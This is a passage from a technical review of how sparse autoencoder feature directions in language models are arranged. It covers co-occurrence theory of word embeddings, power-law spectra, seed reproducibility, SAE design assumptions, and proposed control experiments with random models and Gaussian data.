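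Mᵢⱼ = 2(R(i, j) − 1) / (R(i, j) + 1)

An entry of M is zero when two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and it is close to the logarithm of R when R is near 1. The principal axes of the trained embeddings are the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues. The model learns these axes one at a time, in decreasing order of eigenvalue.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues tested this on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200-dimensional vectors. The first three axes corresponded to biography, government and geography. Computing the vectors directly from M solved 66.3% of a standard set of analogies, compared with 68.0% for Word2vec. Using the logarithm of R instead solved only 8.4%, because the logarithm is very negative for words that almost never occur together, and the fit uses most of its capacity on those pairs.

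The proof that parallelograms are exact therefore uses the logarithm, while training on real text comes closer to M. For the context word "princess", M changes by 0.56 from "man" to "woman" and by 1.02 from "king" to "queen". When attributes have effects this strong, the parallelogram is only approximate.

Karkada, Simon and colleagues also studied the differences between the vectors of paired words, using about 30 pairs for each relation. These differences behaved like one shared vector plus random noise. The shared vector lay mostly along a few leading axes. Past a certain point, adding dimensions added more noise than signal, so the differences became less parallel. Analogy scores often stayed high anyway, because the word vectors also moved further apart, leaving fewer wrong answers near the predicted point.

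This fits the poor parallelograms in real embeddings and the cleaner ones that Li and colleagues obtained by removing distractors, but the theory doesn't predict that word length should be the main distractor. The theory's natural counterpart in a language model is also an early-layer activation rather than a decoder direction, and parallelograms among these activations don't guarantee parallelograms among decoder directions.

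*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the approach from Word2vec to models that predict the next token, again deriving concepts as principal components of the training data's statistics.

### Circles without direct co-occurrence

The time of year is continuous, unlike attributes with two values such as gender. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, assume that the co-occurrence of two months, relative to chance, depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Each row of M is then a shifted copy of the row above, and the eigenvectors of any such matrix are sine and cosine waves. The slowest pair of waves completes one cycle per year and places the months on a circle. The faster waves have smaller amplitudes and add ripples. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an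 open curve.

The predicted shapes closely matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model. The 48 contiguous US states are unevenly spaced, but their coordinates along the leading axes still varied slowly across the map, as the theory suggests.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues then deleted every count of two months occurring together. In embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, the months (excluding "May", which has other meanings) still formed a circle in the right order, because words such as "ski" and "beach" are seasonal too. December and January both occur with "ski", which brings their vectors together even without any direct link. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the circle, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" didn't restore it.

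Two features can point in similar directions because they co-occur with the same other features, even if they never fire together. This could explain why the single-token features in the first layer of GPT-2 have similar directions but almost never fire together. It also limits how well phi can predict cosine similarity for individual pairs, because phi measures only direct co-occurrence. A better predictor would compare how each feature in the pair co-occurs with all the other features.

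### From clusters to a power-law spectrum

Clusters of related features can also produce the uneven eigenvalue spectrum. The following model illustrates this with invented numbers and is not a result from any of the studies.

Suppose that every feature direction in cluster c has the form

dᵢ = √r · u_c + √(1 − r) · eᵢ

where u_c is a unit vector shared by the whole cluster, perpendicular to the shared vectors of other clusters, and eᵢ is a random unit vector. Two features in the same cluster then have a cosine of about r. If the cluster contains a share w_c of all features, the variance of the cloud along u_c is approximately

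λ_c = r · w_c + background

The first term comes from the shared component. The random parts spread their variance evenly over all axes, which gives a background of slightly less than 1/d on each axis in d dimensions. If the cluster sizes fall as a power of their rank, the leading eigenvalues do too, until they approach the background and the curve flattens.

Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features in 2,304 dimensions, r is 0.2, and the largest cluster contains 5% of the features, with the others shrinking as rank^−0.6 to 0.3% for the hundredth. The 100 clusters then range from about 820 features to about 50 and together contain 69% of the dictionary. The first 100 eigenvalues account for about 18% of the variance, and a line fitted to them has a slope of about −0.47, which matches the slope Li and colleagues measured at layer 12. This slope is shallower than the −0.6 of the cluster sizes because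 the background contributes more to the smaller eigenvalues.

The match shows that clusters of plausible size and tightness can produce the slope, but not that they cause it, because r, the largest share and the exponent were all free to vary. The spectrum depends only on the product of tightness and share, r · w_c, so clusters of equal size whose tightness falls with rank would give the same result. A power law in cluster sizes would also need an explanation.

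Text statistics don't automatically provide one. In the model with yes-or-no attributes, the eigenvalues of the table of R fit a log-normal distribution well when the attributes vary widely in strength. The circle of months gives a much steeper decline, with squared amplitudes that eventually fall as the inverse square of the frequency.

A researcher could test the cluster explanation by grouping the features of a real SAE by shared activity, averaging the directions in each group, and measuring how much of the cloud's first 100 axes these averages span. The result could then be compared with that for random groups of the same sizes. The illustration also predicts an average cosine of about 0.2 within groups, nearly ten times the typical deviation from zero for random directions.

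### How learning reshapes a spectrum

A power law in a network's activations could come from its input or from training. Nakamuta and Teramae separate the two in a case they can solve exactly, a wide two-layer linear network that learns to imitate a fixed linear rule, called the teacher. Along axis k, the input's variance falls as k^−a and the teacher's squared strength falls as k^−b.

Each eigenvalue of the hidden layer is the variance of the input along that axis times the average squared weight that the first layer gives it. Four exponents follow:

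- At the start, the weights are random and equally large on every axis, so the spectrum copies the input and has exponent a.
- Early in training, the learned weight on an axis grows in proportion to the input variance times the teacher's strength. Squaring this and multiplying by the variance gives 3a + b.
- Once the network has learned an axis, its two layers must together reproduce the teacher's strength. If both layers change, they share the work and the exponent settles at a + b/2.
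- If the first layer does nearly all the learning, the exponent settles at a + b.

With a = b = 1, for example, the exponent rises from 1 towards 4 and then falls to 1.5 or 2. The network learns the strongest axes first, so one spectrum can have several exponents at once, and the weakest axes keep the exponent of the input. If the weights hardly change during training, the whole spectrum keeps the input's exponent. Nakamuta and Teramae report similar changes in simulations of nonlinear networks of finite width.

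This theory offers a possible reason why the exponents in OLMo and Pythia rose and fell during training. It also means that a slope measured in a finished network doesn't directly reveal the statistics of its training text. But the theory cannot yet explain the slope of −0.47 in Gemma. If both layers learn, a = 0.24 and b = 0.46 would give that slope, but so would a = 0.4 and b = 0.14, and nobody has measured either number for a language model. The solved network also has only one hidden layer, so the theory makes no prediction about depth, and its spectrum describes activations rather than SAE directions.

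### From explanation to prediction

None of these models predicts the spectral slope at a particular layer of a language model's SAE. The bag-of-words network ignores word order, and word embeddings give each word one vector regardless of context, but context matters in a language model. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues found that when a prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the arrangement of the months' representations became more circular from layer to layer. Their theory doesn't explain this change.

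The models also leave out the SAE, which can divide the same arrangement of activations in several ways, as Bhalla and colleagues found with curves.

A direct test would apply the word-embedding theory to SAE features. A researcher would count how often each pair of features fires in the same block of text, build the matrix M from those counts, and find the 2,304-dimensional vectors that best fit it. The researcher could then scale these vectors to length one and compare their cosines and spectrum with those of the real decoder directions. The calculation has almost no adjustable parameters apart from the firing threshold and the block length. To pass the test on Gemma, it would have to reproduce the steeper slope in the middle layers.

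## How much of the geometry comes from the autoencoder itself

The decoder directions come out of a training run with three ingredients: the language model that produces the activations, the text that passes through it, and the SAE's own design, size and random starting point. Any of the three could create clusters or an elongated cloud. Changing one ingredient at a time should tell them apart, because each predicts a different pattern:

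| If the structure comes from | New SAE | Random model weights | New text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | It stays | It disappears | It stays |
| The text | It stays | It stays | It changes |
| The SAE | It changes | It stays | It stays |

The separation is imperfect, since a structure that disappears with random weights may still come from the statistics of the text the model learned its weights from.

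### Different seeds, different features

An SAE's weights start at random values set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in this seed. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the output of a feed-forward layer in Pythia 160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order.

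The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose matched features across two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once with decoder directions and once with encoder weights, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Cosine similarities between random directions in this model's 768 dimensions have a standard deviation of about 0.036, so 0.7 is far too high to be due to chance.

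Only 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more simultaneously active features reduced it.

Some of the unmatched features are interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The feature assigned to it in the other SAE fired on stray characters inside longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of only 0.10.

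This is a problem for parallelograms, which need four particular features. If each feature had a 42% chance of recurring, independently of the others, all four would recur only 3% of the time. Real features are unlikely to be independent, but a crystal found in one dictionary still needs checking in another.

Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so comparisons between layers may overstate how similar their features are. If training leaves many directions near their starting values, features at neighbouring layers will match because they started out the same, regardless of the model. This could account for some of the matches that Cho and colleagues found between Gemma's later layers. A simple check would be whether features with the same index usually match from one layer to the next.

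### How a subspace can recur when its features do not

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, enough to estimate how often each feature recurs, whereas comparing two seeds shows only whether it recurred. Each was a TopK SAE with 16,384 features, 64 active per token. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if any direction there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it.

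The average feature recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs. Roughly half of the features were stable (recurring at least 95% of the time), and 8–10% were unstable (recurring at most 5% of the time). These figures look better than those of Paulo and Belrose partly because the dictionary is smaller and only the decoder directions have to match. With more data, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

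Unstable features also contribute less to reconstruction and next-token prediction. They fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features, so Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Switching off the unstable features still did much less damage. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11% of the descriptions of stable features.

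Unstable features, which do not recur from one SAE to another, still occupy much the same region in different SAEs. For example, suppose one SAE has three features in a plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another has three in the same plane, at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The nearest features across the two SAEs have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no feature recurs. But both sets span the same plane, with the same angles between features and the same covariance.

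To test for this, Gerasimov and colleagues found the main axes of the unstable features in one SAE and measured how much of the variance of another SAE's unstable features lay along them. The share was close to the value within a single SAE. But the shared region is large, with an effective rank (a count of dimensions based on how evenly the features spread over them) of about 450 to 500 out of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for equally large samples of stable features. Even 450 random axes would capture 59% of the variance, so only overlap above that level is informative.

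They also built an artificial dataset in 32 dimensions with 100 true features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 recurred in nearly every SAE, while those in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding features into a few dimensions is enough to make them unstable. The low recurrence rate doesn't quite fit the idea that the learned features only rotate within the plane. With just four evenly spaced features, every direction in the plane would be within 45 degrees of one of them, which is close enough to count as a match, so the learned features probably pointed partly out of the plane.

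Some claims about the geometry depend more than others on which features a training run happens to learn. A claim about the angle between two named features holds across runs only if both features recur. Claims about the spectrum are safer because it combines contributions from the whole dictionary. So are claims about the plane of the weekdays, which can recur even if different features cover it each time. Claims about the lobes are probably safer too, since a feature can be replaced by a neighbour without moving the boundary between code and prose, but Li and colleagues did not repeat their clustering with other seeds.

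The geometry results rely most on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where SAE features appear fairly stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on that layer, 56.3% of features were stable and only 1.3% were unstable. However, these were TopK SAEs, so the result may not carry over to Gemma Scope's SAEs, which use thresholds. Stability also varies with depth, with 65.3% of features stable at layer 7 and 68.1% at layer 18, so a study of trends across layers should train several SAEs at each layer.

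### What each design can detect

Changing the type of SAE changes the stability as well. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on layer 7 of GPT-2, including these three:

| Type of SAE | Active per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on total strength | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| Threshold for each feature (JumpReLU) | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
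| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The most reproducible SAE is also the worst at reconstructing the activations. Reproducibility alone doesn't show that an SAE has found the model's own features, because a restrictive design can make every training run reach the same poor solution.

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that every sparse autoencoder design assumes something about how concepts lie in activation space. They start from a feature's receptive field, the region in which it fires. For a feature with a ReLU or a threshold, this region is one side of a flat boundary, so the feature can pick out a concept cleanly only if some flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. A TopK feature fires when it is among the k strongest, which makes its region wedge-shaped. This suits concepts that differ in angle, but fixing k amounts to assuming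 that every concept has the same number of dimensions.

Suppose three concepts lie along one line, at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the origin. A threshold can isolate the farthest, or the farthest two, but no single threshold isolates the middle one. The angle can't separate them either, because all three point the same way.

Hindupur and colleagues summarize their tests in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025). They first scored how well single features picked out each artificial cluster in two dimensions. ReLU and threshold SAEs scored poorly on a cluster that no straight line could separate from the rest, and TopK also did poorly. In a 128-dimensional test with clusters of varying dimensionality, TopK had high errors on clusters with more than k dimensions. The SAEs showed similar weaknesses when applied to a small language model trained on formal languages and to DINOv2, a vision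 model.

Their alternative, SpaDE, computes −λ‖x − wᵢ‖² for an activation x and each stored point wᵢ, then converts the results into nonnegative strengths that add up to 1. With stored points at 1, 2 and 3 and λ = 1, an activation at 2 gives the middle point a strength of 1 and the others 0.

A dictionary like this consists of points rather than directions. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish the two by what they can reconstruct. Directions can take any positive strength, so their combinations fill an unbounded cone. Points whose strengths add up to 1 can only reach the region between them, and they act as landmarks on the shape that the data form. Scaling such points to length one would lose information, and cosine similarity would be the wrong way to compare them. The parallelograms, lobes and spectra measured so far therefore all depend on the decision to describe concepts as directions.

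How much this decision alters the geometry is unknown, because Hindupur and colleagues tested which concepts an SAE finds, not the angles within its dictionary. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence that different types of SAE have similar geometry. It compared each feature of a TopK SAE at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B with its closest counterpart in an ordinary ReLU SAE, and the cosines were much higher than between two random dictionaries. The paper's conclusion that the two types share a universal geometry is too strong, since any two SAEs that learn something from the same activations should match more closely than random dictionaries do.

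Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, asked whether the structure of concepts forms in the language model or in the SAE. They compared clusters for months, weekdays and chemical elements in three models, before and after sparse encoding. In eight of nine cases, the shortest network joining the cluster centres became shorter after encoding. But they measured these distances after a UMAP projection, which distorts the gaps between clusters, and they studied the strengths of features rather than their directions.

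### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Three known effects of SAE training move the decoder directions in calculable ways. Each depends on dictionary size or on correlations between features.

Feature splitting adds close neighbours. When a general feature splits into several specific ones, the new directions share a common component. If that component accounts for a share r of each direction's squared length, and the remaining parts are orthogonal to each other, any two of the new features have a cosine of r. Splitting also adds features to that part of the space, which makes the eigenvalue spectrum steeper if it happens mostly in regions that are already crowded, but has little effect on the spectrum if all regions grow in proportion.

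Llama Scope includes dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 features. In a case study using them, He and colleagues started from a feature for historical events that harmed humanity and collected its six nearest neighbours from each of two smaller SAEs and 24 from a larger one. All 36 concerned wars, pandemics, disasters or similar events. The lowest cosine similarity among them was 0.28, while the highest among random directions was about 0.1. The larger SAE had a feature that fired only on Brexit, whereas the smaller ones had a general feature for historical movements.

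A larger dictionary thus adds detail to an existing neighbourhood. The case doesn't show that this neighbourhood became more crowded than others, because He and colleagues scaled the number of neighbours in proportion to dictionary size.

Feature absorption pulls the direction of a specific feature towards that of a general one. Suppose the directions s for "starts with S" and t for the word "short" are perpendicular unit vectors, and the activation for "short" is s + t. An SAE with one feature along s and another along t needs both to reconstruct this activation. It can use just one if the "short" feature points along (s + t)/√2 instead and the "starts with S" feature is inactive on this word. The cosine between the two features then rises from 0 to 0.71. If the features for "short" and "snake" both absorb s in this way, the cosine between them is 0.5, even though the two words' own directions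 are perpendicular.

Absorption therefore makes features point in similar directions but prevents them from firing on the same token. This weakens the link between cosine similarity and firing on the same tokens, though the features can still fire within the same block of 256 tokens.

Feature hedging, a name that comes from Chanin and colleagues, happens when the dictionary has no room for a feature that correlates with others. Suppose it has a feature for a but none for b, and b is present, at equal strength, on a share q of the tokens where a occurs. The decoder direction that gives the smallest squared error is the average of the activations on which the feature fires, which is proportional to

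a + q·b

The direction for a therefore tilts towards b. Any other feature that accompanies b equally often tilts the same way, and the cosine between the two directions becomes q²/(1 + q²). With q = 0.5 the cosine is 0.2, the same tightness that produced a slope of −0.47 in the earlier illustration with 100 clusters. A single missing feature for "this text is code" could pull thousands of code features together in this way.

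Hedging can also push directions apart. If the SAE's constant already supplies the average amount of b, the features account only for the difference from that average, so those that rarely occur with b tilt away from b.

In all of these cases, the relation is already present in the activations. The activation for "short" contains s, and activations in code contain b. The SAE determines whether the relation appears as a separate feature or as an angle between features, so the same activations could produce a flat spectrum in one dictionary and a steep one in another.

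Hedging should decrease as the dictionary grows, because b eventually gets its own feature, but splitting and absorption should increase. Gemma Scope has layer 12 SAEs of several sizes, from about 16,000 features to a million, which could be compared to test this. If the lobes are less distinct in the larger SAEs, hedging is a likely cause.

### Random models and random dictionaries

The remaining way to isolate the SAE's effect is to remove what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Some copies kept the trained token embeddings and others had random ones. In a separate control, every occurrence of a token received a new random vector, so the vectors did not identify the tokens.

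Automatic descriptions of features scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models in many settings, especially for the larger models. The descriptions scored near chance for the control without token identities. One explanation is that text is already sparse, since any given word is rare, and random layers preserve this. If an activation is x = Dz, with sparse strengths z and directions D, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the same sparse strengths.

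However, features in the trained models covered a wider range of tokens in later layers, while those in the random copies stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth.

Reproducibility separates trained from random models much more sharply. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, although automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. The text and the SAE's training method are therefore not enough to make the same directions recur; the model must also have learned something.

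Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the model. They worked mainly at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features. One version kept its decoder directions at their random starting values throughout training. Another let them move only while their cosine similarity with the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. A third froze the encoder.

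| Measure | Randomised versions | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The gap in the first row is larger than it looks, because the random dictionary leaves 0.21 of the variance unexplained, 40% more than the trained SAE's 0.15. Still, random directions form no real parallelograms or lobes, and they score fairly close to a trained SAE on the measures researchers usually use. Good scores on these measures are therefore not evidence that the directions are arranged in a meaningful way.

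Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary SAEs also stay close to their random start, because the loss levels off early while the decoder directions have barely moved. Even so, directions that are mostly random can form an elongated cloud. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as 0.8 times a random vector plus 0.6 times a learned one. If a large group of directions shares the same learned vector, its members have a cosine of about 0.36 with one another, which is more than the 0.2 needed in the cluster illustration.

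### The missing control

These experiments evaluate descriptions, reconstruction, usefulness and reproducibility. Nobody appears to have published measurements of the lobes or the spectral slope for SAEs trained on a random model. Li and colleagues compared real directions with random ones and with shuffled labels, but these comparisons can't replace the missing measurements because neither involves training an SAE.

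A suitable experiment would train SAEs of one design and size, with several seeds each, on four sources of data:

- activations from layer 12 of the trained model;
- activations from a copy with random weights but the trained embeddings;
- activations from a copy in which everything is random;
- Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations.

If g is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, then x = μ + Lg is a Gaussian vector with the same mean μ and covariance Σ = LLᵀ as the activations. Such data are as elongated as the real activations but contain no sparse features, clusters or circles. Heap and colleagues used Gaussian controls in some smaller experiments, but matched only the mean and standard deviation, which removes the correlations between coordinates and therefore most of the elongation that needs explaining.

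If an SAE trained on the Gaussian vectors also has a slope near −0.47, we don't need concepts to explain the spectrum. Korznikov and colleagues use a simpler version of this null as one way to choose starting directions, drawing them from a Gaussian with the activations' covariance and scaling them to length one. A large dictionary made this way has nearly the same spectrum as the activations. Li and colleagues report that the activations' eigenvalues decay more slowly than the dictionary's, so this method should give too shallow a slope. Training might steepen it, because an SAE with few active features gains little from covering low-variance axes. Its directions could therefore concentrate on the high-variance axes even when the data are Gaussian.

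Testing the lobes requires a more careful control than independent Gaussian vectors, which have no passages in which features could fire together. The control should give each artificial passage one shared vector, drawn with the covariance of real passage averages, and add separate variation for each token. Features that point towards the shared vector would then tend to fire in the same passages. Lobes that match the geometry could therefore appear even though the data contain no concepts, and only agreement above the level in this control would need further explanation.

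A copy of the model with random weights could also produce lobes, because its layers would still mix information from earlier tokens into each position, roughly by averaging it. In a passage of code, every activation would then contain some information about nearby brackets and semicolons. If the lobes in such a copy matched the directions as well as they do in the trained model, the text and the transformer's design would be enough to explain the lobes.

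Training SAEs with five seeds for each of the four sources would take a modest amount of compute, at most about 240 hours on one GPU. This estimate is based on Korznikov and colleagues, who needed about 12 hours on one GPU for each SAE, with a dictionary more than four times as large as the one Li and colleagues used.
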